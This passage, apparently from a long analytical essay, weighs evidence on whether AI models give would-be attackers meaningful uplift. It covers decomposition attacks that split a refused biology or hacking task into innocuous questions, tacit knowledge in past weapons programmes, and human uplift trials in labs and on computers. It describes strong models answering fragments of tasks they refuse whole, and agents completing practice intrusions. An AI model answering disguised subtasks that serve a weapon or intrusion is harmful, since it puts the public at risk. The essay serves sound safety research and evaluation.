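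Grok-4.3 was both the judge and one of the consultants, and models tend to give higher scores to their own writing. If that were the main cause of the gain, Grok's help should have raised scores more than GPT-5.5's, and it didn't. The judge could still have given higher scores to the style of any strong model, or to detail whether or not it was correct. Russinovich and colleagues acknowledge possible bias in the judge and say it is uncertain whether higher-scoring text gives anyone more real capability.

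The biology half of the study is stronger in one respect, because GPT-5.5 blocked the direct requests under its ordinary safeguards, so its refusals did not depend on the added instruction. It averaged zero on those requests, while Grok-4.3 was less strict and averaged 26.0. Splitting the task therefore got useful-looking material from a model that refused the task as a whole. But the orchestrator scored 62.3 on its own, far above either strong model's average on direct requests, so an attacker could have achieved most of the score without consulting either strong model.

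### What survives the objections

The best-supported finding is that a strong model can refuse a whole task but still help with it when it is split into parts. Studies found this with GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.5 on written biology answers, and two strong models on software tasks that a program graded. The studies have different weaknesses, so no single flaw explains all of these results.

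The size of the uplift is much less certain. Measured against a fairer baseline, GPT-5 adds between 12 and 18 points on the biology questions, not 44. The recovery rates in the Microsoft study are based on as few as three tasks and probably include some successes due to lucky retries. The cybersecurity results also apply to a stricter policy than the one attackers faced.

The finding that results depend on the orchestrator is better supported. Every orchestrator received the same added instruction, so it can't explain why one Gemma model solved eight tasks and the other none. Luck could explain some of the gap, since a better model is more likely to have a near miss among its failures, but hardly all of it. To that extent the sceptics are right that access to a strong model is not enough, and that a person or another model must be able to use its answers. But the model that did this best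 has 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and runs on the attacker's own hardware. It often succeeded on short exercises with immediate feedback, though on BountyBench, with GPT-5.5 as consultant, it still failed six of its nine candidates.

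## Why software is easier to assemble from fragments than a physical weapon

In the Microsoft experiments, the orchestrator that made the best use of a consultant tested each answer as soon as it arrived and used the failures to choose its next question. This works only if the test is quick and easy to run and gives a clear result. Programmers can usually run such a test, but people working with physical materials often can't, especially when the materials are alive. Success at assembling programs is therefore weak evidence that attackers could assemble a weapon in the same way.

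Suppose Maria has finished her application for tracking borrowed tools and decides to make a hard cheese that ripens for six months. In both projects she asks a series of separate questions and gets good answers. She usually sees an error in the application within seconds, corrects it and tries again. But if the cheese turns out bitter, she has lost the milk and half a year, and she can't tell whether the cause was the milk, the cellar or a mistake she made on the first afternoon.

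| | Software | Physical work, especially with living material |
|---|---|---|
| How soon an error shows | Often within seconds | Sometimes after weeks, or only in the finished product |
| What a retry costs | A little computing time | Time, materials and sometimes a risk of discovery |
| How parts fit together | Through documented interfaces | Differently in each place, depending on equipment and conditions |
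| Copying a success | Exact copies at almost no cost | Someone must make each new one |
| Materials and manual skill | A computer and no manual skill | Both, often in several specialities |

### Slow feedback and costly retries

Errors need not accumulate if the attacker can catch each one early and retry the step. In the earlier example of 20 steps at 80% accuracy, such an attacker needs an average of 25 single-step attempts to finish all 20. That takes about two hours at five minutes per attempt, but almost a year at two weeks per attempt.

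The gap widens if errors show only in the finished product, because the average then rises to about 1,735 steps. An automated harness could finish these in six days at five minutes per step, whereas at two weeks per step they would take 67 years, or less if several attempts can run side by side. Software can therefore be built through a wasteful process that would make a slow physical project hopeless.

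On these assumptions, hidden errors are a more serious obstacle to an attacker than errors that use up scarce materials. If every error shows immediately, an attacker with enough materials for 30 attempts in total has about a 97% chance of completing all 20 steps. The chance is 62% with enough for 25 attempts and 15% with enough for 22, so a modest reserve makes a large difference. But if half of the errors go unnoticed, the chance is only about 9%, even with unlimited materials.

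*Tacit Knowledge*, an essay from Second Thoughts, describes how someone in an improvised laboratory might see an experiment fail and not understand why for weeks, if ever. Each step takes dozens of small judgements, and problems at different steps interact.

### Parts, copies and hands

A computer also executes program code exactly as written, whereas a person has to interpret laboratory instructions, and details can get lost on the way. *Inventing the Methods Section* gives the brand of plastic tube as an example. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, points out that the same instructions may also need changes in a new laboratory, because equipment, supplies and even the local water differ. Export controls also force covert programmes to buy from whoever will sell, so the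 parts may not be compatible.

One group's success matters more for software because a working program can be copied. Suppose 100 groups independently attempt the same project, each with a 1% chance of success. There is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If the product is a program, that group can send it to the other 99 within minutes, so the threat depends mostly on whether any group succeeds. A group that makes a physical object can give the others at most a better set of instructions, and each must still find the materials and do the work.

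### Where the contrast weakens

Software's advantages are largest in a test environment. The Microsoft benchmark task came with a grader whose checks the attacker could read, but someone else's live network doesn't. It may also run different versions of the software, and a failed attempt may alert its defenders. If each failure has a one in five chance of ending the intrusion for good, the chance of completing the same 20 steps falls from near certainty to about 38%. Defenders who notice the attempt may also fix the flaw, which makes every copy of the tool useless wherever people install the fix.

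An attacker who can practice on a copy of the same software regains some of the advantage, but this practice leaves out anything specific to the target. Intrusion into a well-defended system therefore falls between the two columns of the table.

Biology is becoming more like software, because computers now do part of the work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes increasingly automated workflows that use specialised models and analytical tools. One such model produced a new hypothesis in 2025 about how cancer cells behave. Bettelheim and Owens report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026) that a Stanford team used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. In such work, an agent can propose a design, check it on a computer and revise it almost as quickly as it would a program.

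However, such a check compares the design with a model of biology, and the model may be wrong. Someone also has to make the physical product. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, locates the risk in the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing, which together can turn a digital design into a physical product. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, notes that some people worry about automated laboratories that would carry out orders remotely. These would reduce the need for manual skill, but their operators would see part of the task and could refuse it, so the attacker would have to hide the purpose from them as well as from the consultant.

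### What tacit knowledge is

Much of the disagreement about physical weapons concerns tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea in the mid-20th century, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". A cheesemaker may know from the feel of the curd that it is ready to cut but be unable to explain that feeling to someone else.

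In the 20-step example, tacit knowledge raises both the chance of getting a step right and the chance of noticing a mistake. With unlimited retries, someone who gets 95% of steps right and notices nine errors in ten has a 90% chance of finishing correctly, compared with 9% for the attacker who gets 80% right and notices half of the errors. The figures are invented, but they show why experience could matter so much even if both people have the same instructions.

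*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article by Jia, Bostock, Mak and four other scientists from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is expert judgement that is tacit only because nobody has written it down or because it is hard to find. The second is bodily skill, such as a steady hand, which takes practice however good the description is. The third is communal knowledge, which is spread across a team whose members have learnt to work together.

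What counts as tacit also changes over time. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis gives the example of a technique for copying DNA that is now routine. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that any laboratory can buy. Revill and Jefferson (2014) argue that information technology has partly eroded other tacit knowledge in the life sciences. This erosion is continuing. The New York Times (2026) describes a journal that publishes videos of experiments, a website where scientists discuss their protocols, and a company that records laboratory work with cameras, microphones and sensors.

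### Secret programmes that could not integrate their work

The main historical case for the importance of tacit knowledge comes from *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015), which studies the biological weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo. By her account, all five fell short of their aims, mainly because of problems with expertise and organisation rather than access to materials or documents.

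Her clearest example is a Soviet weapon designed at one institute and meant to be produced at a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant received detailed written instructions and samples but took five years to achieve production. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the original designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments and tests, and the result still differed from the original. The staff had these difficulties even though they had relevant training, the instructions and samples were complete by any ordinary standard, and nobody was hiding the purpose from them.

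The example is limited evidence about a small group today. The plant had to produce a military weapon on an industrial scale, which is far harder than making a small amount. Its staff also couldn't ask follow-up questions about their instructions, as someone with a language model can.

Secrecy made integration harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that Soviet authorities avoided direct links between parts of the programme so that no individual would know too much, which caused serious trouble when work had to pass from one stage to the next. In her reply to reviews of her book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), she adds that advances at the better institutes failed to spread to the others. Covert programmes also tended to choose people for loyalty over competence, and in some, fear of punishment led staff to falsify results.

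A compartmentalised programme resembles a decomposition attack carried out with people. Each team sees only its own subtask, so it cannot tell whether its answer fits the whole or warn another team about a conflict. An attack's orchestrator has some advantages over a Soviet ministry, since one person or model knows the whole goal, can read all the fragments in minutes, and does not rely on people protecting their careers. Still, the history suggests that withholding the purpose from contributors hinders the work even when they are all on the same side.

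No one can isolate how much compartmentalisation held these programmes back, because there were only five of them and their results had many causes. The Soviet programme also suffered from political interference and a poor economic system. The American one disappointed its military for different reasons, including divided management and low priority.

Aum Shinrikyo is the only terrorist group among the five. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, it spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage. Most of the staff were novices. When the group moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid detection, it lost practical knowledge it had built up. Despite these failures with biological weapons, the group attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995.

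### How much a weapon has to do

In the roundtable, the political scientist Jacques Hymans praises the book but objects that it doesn't say clearly enough what counts as success. An army needs a weapon that it can aim, that has predictable effects and that spares its own troops, but someone who only wants to kill many people doesn't. Hymans points to an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979, which might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. This happened years before the programme had what the book treats as a finished weapon. He also notes that South Africa's programme succeeded in its main assigned task of supplying means of assassination.

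Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a weapon, by her definition, must cause mass casualties when someone delivers it, and that an accident isn't a delivery. She left out a 1984 attack by a religious group in Oregon because it was crude and meant for localised contamination. The definition is reasonable for a study of military programmes, but it doesn't fully answer Hymans, because the accident suggests that an unfinished product can be enough for a disaster, and a smaller attack can still do serious harm.

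Even on her definition, a lack of tacit knowledge delays weapons programmes more than it prevents them. The United States and the Soviet Union both got working weapons in the end. Dennis reaches the same view about nuclear programmes. He expects a lack of tacit knowledge to cause early failures, higher costs and longer timelines, but probably not to stop a determined state. He values the delay mainly because it gives other governments time to react.

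### The case against relying on inexperience

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments should stop treating tacit knowledge as protection. They reason that knowledge someone can put into words is by definition no longer tacit, and that a language model may be able to supply it (summarised in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, 2026). They therefore break technical work into "elements of success", such as obtaining what a project needs and carrying out its procedures, and ask whether a model can give guidance on each.

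Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who built a bomb largely from information he found online. His notes record how he chose between alternatives and worked through unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey judge that this work was more complex than much of the laboratory work people assume a novice can't do. They also asked three AI models from 2024 about a demanding laboratory task and judged their guidance accurate.

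Breivik's case shows that a motivated person can acquire the skill alone, but not that the skill was unnecessary, since he needed repeated trials to succeed. It is also a single case that the researchers chose because he succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up rarely leave a record. His materials weren't alive, so they posed fewer of the problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. Accurate text is only the third of the six measures of success in misuse experiments, and Brent and McKelvey's dialogues don't show whether a novice could have followed the models' guidance.

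Jia and colleagues make a more limited claim that is easier to defend. They rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they object to treating all of these skills as one barrier because they think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic ones.

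As evidence that people can learn the basic skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual engineering biology competition. They add that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error, which would raise a beginner's chance of success at each step.

The numbers of students are better evidence that these skills can be taught than that people can teach themselves. Students usually have instructors, working equipment and someone to ask when a result looks odd. A person working in secret lacks most of this, although a model can now answer some of the questions an instructor would. The argument depends mostly on the claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills, and outsiders can't easily check that claim without details that nobody should publish.

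Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best answer to both groups is that AI-generated instructions can contain critical errors that an expert would catch but a novice would miss. Even perfect instructions don't give anyone the skill to adjust them to local conditions. She also argues that skills people can put into words are only one part of tacit knowledge. The rest lies in what individuals do without being aware of it, in teams, and in how an organisation arranges its work. Later stages of a weapon's development need different specialists from the early ones, and a failure at any stage can ruin the whole project.

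Jia and colleagues could reply that common failures have documented fixes, so a beginner more often needs to recognise a known problem than to solve a new one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mostly asks what it takes to build a mass-casualty weapon through all its stages, while Jia and colleagues ask what it takes to produce something dangerous. If crude harm is enough for the attacker, Hymans's objection applies and inexperience is less of a barrier than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests. If the attacker needs production at scale and reliable delivery, her evidence is the best available and Breivik's case does little to weaken it.

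Bettelheim and Owens report a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought that AI either already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The survey measures opinion, so a 2025 trial that put novices in a real laboratory, and its later reanalysis, are more direct evidence of how much a model helps them.

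### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment to test whether outsiders could design a nuclear weapon from public sources. The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of the experiment.

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to produce a "credible" weapon design without secret information. A third joined in 1965, and one of the first two left in 1966. They could use the laboratory's computers, but could communicate with the committee that oversaw them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression would give away an answer. The work took three years instead of the one Livermore had expected.

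After their final briefing at Livermore, the weapons designer James Frank told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. If he was right, experts could already turn scattered public information into a working design six decades ago, without AI.

In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) doubts that the records support this. He notes that censors removed most of the evaluation before releasing the report. In the few surviving sentences of an official critique, two reviewers write that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Frank's remark reached the public decades later and is vague about size. Frank also called the experiment a success in official briefings, and a State Department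 announcement described the design as workable, but the public versions give no basis for either statement. The experiment may have succeeded, but the public record isn't enough to establish that.

The physicists couldn't establish whether their device would work, because they had no way to test it and the more accurate computer codes were secret. According to the Nuclear Museum, they inferred that they had succeeded partly from how their audiences reacted. Even if every fragment they used was correct, they had to rely on the laboratory to find out whether the whole device would work.

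Frank also placed the physicists in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates and doubted that just any three could have done the same. The experiment is therefore evidence about what an expert could do in a decomposition attack, and it suggests that such a person may need less help from a consultant than one might hope. It gives little reason to think that a beginner could have combined the same publications.

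Even with a workable design, an attacker would still have to build the weapon. The experiment's report estimated that the plants to make the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year, and would need several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still regards access to that material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein adds that someone would then have to make the parts and assemble the device without dying.

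Livermore's early history shows that good documents may not be enough to build a working weapon. Dennis recounts that the new laboratory's designers had all the written knowledge of the older laboratory at Los Alamos, but their first two tests still failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the tower under the device standing. The designers were trying new ideas, so a faithful copy of an older weapon might have worked. But they also had a test site where they could see the failures and a government that would pay for the next attempt.

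## What trials with human participants show

A human uplift trial measures fairly directly how much a language model would help an inexperienced attacker. Researchers give some people a model and others only internet access, set both groups the same task, and compare how far they get.

Trials with human participants test only part of a decomposition attack. Participants split the work into questions themselves and have to turn the answers into a plan, an experiment or an intrusion. In most trials, however, they could ask openly for what they needed, often because the researchers had switched off the models' safeguards. The results therefore help show whether people can combine a model's answers and act on them, but provide little evidence about whether a model would answer disguised subtasks.

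This openness probably makes the trials overstate what a secretive attacker would gain, because such an attacker has to leave out context. Public models can also have stronger safeguards than the ones in the trials. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1, which has additional safeguards against some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. But participants work fixed hours for pay, while a determined attacker can work for much longer.

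### Trials that graded written plans

The first trials tested only planning. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model from 2023 and some with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports the result as p = 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap between the two groups at least this large 64% of the time. The teams' backgrounds seemed to matter more. Two teams that had a model but no background in biology or language models came last and third from last.

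OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models much weaker than current ones and had too few participants to rule out a moderate effect.

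Anthropic found more uplift in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some of them could use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The gains contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. But in an earlier trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

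Amazon later ran a far larger trial to assess a model before releasing it. The 527 participants, who had limited scientific training, planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only internet search, a second had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

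Only the radiological plans met that standard, although the experts judged the model's instruction to be at least expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones. This suggests that good answers alone are not enough to materially improve a plan. The evidence is not conclusive, because each chemical group had only about 45 people and the strict rule could have missed a moderate gain. Amazon then added safeguards to the model, and in a retest it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

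UK AISI measured a clearer effect on a narrower task, writing a laboratory protocol. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of success rates is smaller. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times as high.

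AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-generated protocols worked. But a novice may be unable to follow even a feasible protocol. In Amazon's trial, nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would succeed.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on execution comes from a trial by the research organisation Active Site in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model a sensitive biological workflow. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without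 safety filters.

Participants received goals but no instructions, and nobody taught them to use the equipment. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. This trial measured physical outcomes rather than the quality of a text, and the staff who measured them didn't know which group each sample came from.

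Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. METR's evaluators and others had reason to expect a larger effect, because OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

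The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with these success rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The result rules out the dramatic improvement that many people expected, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference.

Other measures favoured the AI group. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed every step except the final step of one task. These results aren't independent, because anyone who completed a late step had also completed the earlier ones. In a statistical model, the probability that AI had helped people progress was between 81% and 96% for each of the four tasks.

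After seeing the data, the researchers also pooled the success rates from all five tasks. They estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% probability that the true factor lies between 0.74 (a loss of about a quarter) and 2.62. The estimated probability that AI provides some benefit was 85.5%.

For the three core tasks together, the estimated success rate with AI was 1.32 times the internet group's, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's rate was 6.6%, so the rate with AI would be between about 5% and 15%. A rate near the top of that range would matter if many people were trying, even though most would still fail.

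The clearest benefit was in cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy and growing. About 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

In the internet group, 55% of the beginners succeeded at cell culture with neither a teacher nor AI. Scientists usually learn cell culture from a colleague at the bench, and many expected it to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. The result supports the view of Jia and colleagues that people can learn some basic laboratory skills by themselves. Participants may have picked up part of the technique by watching it, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

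The trial made the work easier than a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. The researchers also split the workflow into separate tasks, so participants had to combine answers within each task but didn't have to integrate the tasks into one project or resolve every conflict between them. Even the 5% success rate therefore isn't an estimate of how many could have completed a whole project.

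Other conditions probably limited what the participants achieved. They couldn't study outside their sessions or consult another person, and they had only four hours of training in using language models. More skilled users might have gained more from AI. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image. A photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment.

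More use of the models wasn't associated with more success in cell culture. By contrast, AISI reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with a model, but it gives no sample sizes in its summary. Even a strong association wouldn't show that the extra questions helped, because persistent people may both ask more and try harder.

An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, made a similar comparison with ten novices and also found no significant difference, but it was far too small to resolve the uncertainty left by the larger trial.

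### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The low success rate in the Active Site trial doesn't show why participants failed, and readers disagreed about the cause. Some took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on manual skill, while others thought the models had given poor advice. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks that bears on this dispute.

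Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined one of the core tasks. Before doing the physical work, participants had to choose the right components from a supplied set and a suitable method for combining them. This choice only required reading and analysing data, so a language model should have been able to help. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for the task. The original scoring counted 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people produced the required result. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but failed at the physical work.

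The original scoring had counted a request as correct if it included the right components, even if it also included wrong ones. A participant could therefore get full marks for the request and then use the wrong components, in which case the failed attempt would not measure their practical skill. The notebooks recorded what participants had used in their last attempt, and 27 had used the wrong combination. Another four had used the right components with the wrong method. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked.

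| Outcome for the 60 people with AI who requested materials | Original scoring | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Unworkable components or method | 4 | 31 |
| Workable choice, but failed in the laboratory | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the original scoring, 44 of the 48 failures (92%) seemed to come from the physical work. In the reanalysis, 17 (35%) did. The success rate at the hands-on stage rose from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29).

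The conversations help explain the wrong choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave incorrect advice and handled poorly written questions badly. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended unsuitable materials for this task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was about equally likely to request the right ones.

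This suggests that much of the failure came from wrong advice, and from participants' inability to recognise it, rather than from a lack of manual skill. Participants could describe the task openly, so concealing its purpose didn't cause the models' errors. The participants' failure to notice those errors fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that novices miss mistakes an expert would catch.

The reanalysis can't establish how many more people would have succeeded with good advice. If the 31 people with unworkable choices had made workable ones and succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who chose correctly, there would have been about 13 more successes, raising the whole AI group's success rate on this task from 16% to 32%. But the people who chose correctly were probably more careful or better at judging advice, so the others might have done worse in the lab.

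Because the recount uses each person's last attempt, it could also misidentify why some people failed. Someone might have started with a workable choice, made a mistake by hand, and then switched to an unworkable one because they thought the first choice was at fault. The recount would attribute that failure to the choice. A wrong entry in a notebook also doesn't show by itself that a model recommended it, since participants could misread advice, leave out information or make their own decision.

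These counts also don't provide a new estimate of uplift. They cover only the AI group and only one task. An estimate would need the same recount for people who had only the internet, and the trial's main measure required success at two other tasks as well. Of the 29 people who made workable choices, 17 still failed, so a lack of manual skill may have been a substantial obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and conclude that a new trial might find more uplift. This is plausible, since better advice would remove one common cause of failure, but testing the advice can't show how many novices would then complete the physical work.

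Such trials are hard to repeat as fast as models improve. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The commentary proposes large trials about every six months, with written tests of individual models in between. The 2025 trial provides a baseline for these because it measured how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

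### Novices working at a computer

AI helped much more when the whole task could be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Some participants could use several language models, while others had only the internet. Access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%.

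The paper describes this as making novices "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5. This is still a large gain, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, excludes 1, the value that would mean no effect. Even with AI, the participants got more than four out of five problems wrong on this overall measure.

The results for the written and multiple-choice problems came from only ten participants, who had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, typically one each. The ten participants gave many answers, but these describe the participants themselves more precisely than novices in general. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts,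 which a typical beginner lacks.

The novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the study aimed to give them ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. It shows that a novice with a model can produce better answers than an expert working quickly without one, but it does not show that the novice can use those answers as well as an expert can.

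Language models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49% alone, compared with 25% for the novices using them. On another set, the scores were 61% and 42%. Participants apparently failed to get the best answers from the models or replaced right answers with wrong ones. An attacker would lose capability in the same way when questioning a model, judging its answers and combining them, but part of that loss may disappear if the attacker hands more of the work to the model.

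One exception to this pattern was Humanity's Last Exam, on which participants with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few of these participants had found exam questions posted online, which makes the result harder to interpret, even though the researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early.

AI brought no gain on only one set, a long virology design problem. People without AI scored 58% and people with it 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect the reason was a paper they had given to all the human participants, which contained the key to the problem. The models didn't receive the paper and had to find suitable literature themselves. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help.

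If that explanation is right, a model helps less when the attacker already has the best source. The result could also mean that the models helped novices find information but not apply it over a long task. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because nobody attempted the same problem without the paper.

The trial also provides some evidence about refusals, because its models had safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble getting past them. This percentage and the others they report for participants match counts out of 77, but the study had only 57 people, so some were probably counted more than once. Many questions also came from ordinary knowledge tests, and a model might answer those even if the user didn't disguise them. The figure therefore doesn't show how often safeguards would stop someone pursuing an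 actual attack.

### Novices attacking computer systems

A trial that AISI commissioned from RAND found little sign that novices using the chatbots of 2025 do better at hacking than at laboratory work, although software's quick feedback might be expected to help them. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, split 157 people of different skill levels into halves with and without AI. Each participant worked on practice systems, where a full attack was a chain of tasks.

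Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. The researchers treat this as limited evidence that novices gain more, because most of their estimates of uplift on whole chains were not statistically significant.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in a chain, where it seemed to give them enough basic knowledge or encouragement to begin. Similarly, in the Active Site laboratory trial, people with AI got further through the procedures but did not finish the core tasks more often. Counting only early progress would have shown a benefit in both trials and overestimated how many people reached the end.

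In the hacking trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a question at least once, and 40% of these people needed three or more follow-up messages. The refusals slowed them down and may have lowered the measured uplift. They probably don't explain the failures on the harder chains, because the other half reported no refusals and hardly anyone finished those chains.

A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands and test the results itself. With versions of Claude available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that drew on no real security knowledge, and stepped in mainly when a process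 hung.

The researchers did not recruit novices to operate the agent or compare them with an unaided group, so they didn't measure how many would have managed to install and direct it. In at least one case, an agent also built on progress that a different model had left on the target. Still, the result changes how one should read the human trial. Much of the difficulty there had been in carrying a model's answers over to a computer, noticing what had gone wrong and deciding what to ask next, and the agent did that work itself.

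The practice systems had no defenders, and agents don't succeed everywhere. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a November trial of penetration testing, the authorised search for weaknesses in a system. The researchers also ran the trial's AI tool by itself, with the same environment and testing budget as the participants. The tool, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model instead of Claude, failed to gain a foothold on any machine inside the network. Both the model and the target differed from those in RAND's test, so the two results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. They do show that solving a set of practice challenges doesn't establish that an agent can replace a skilled person in a larger network.

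### Whether beginners or experts gain more

If the sceptics are right, people who already know a field should get more out of a model, because they can ask better questions and catch bad answers. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts' accuracy rose more than students', though neither rise was statistically significant. Results were similar in a large hacking competition, where the organiser, Hack The Box, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. This wasn't a randomised trial, so the teams that used AI may have differed from the others in other ways.

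In RAND's hacking trial, by contrast, the estimated gain was larger among novices. Task difficulty may be one reason for the difference. Experts can already do an easy task alone, so only beginners have much to gain. On a hard task, a beginner may fail even with good advice, while an expert needs only the information they lack. If so, which group benefits more would depend on the task.

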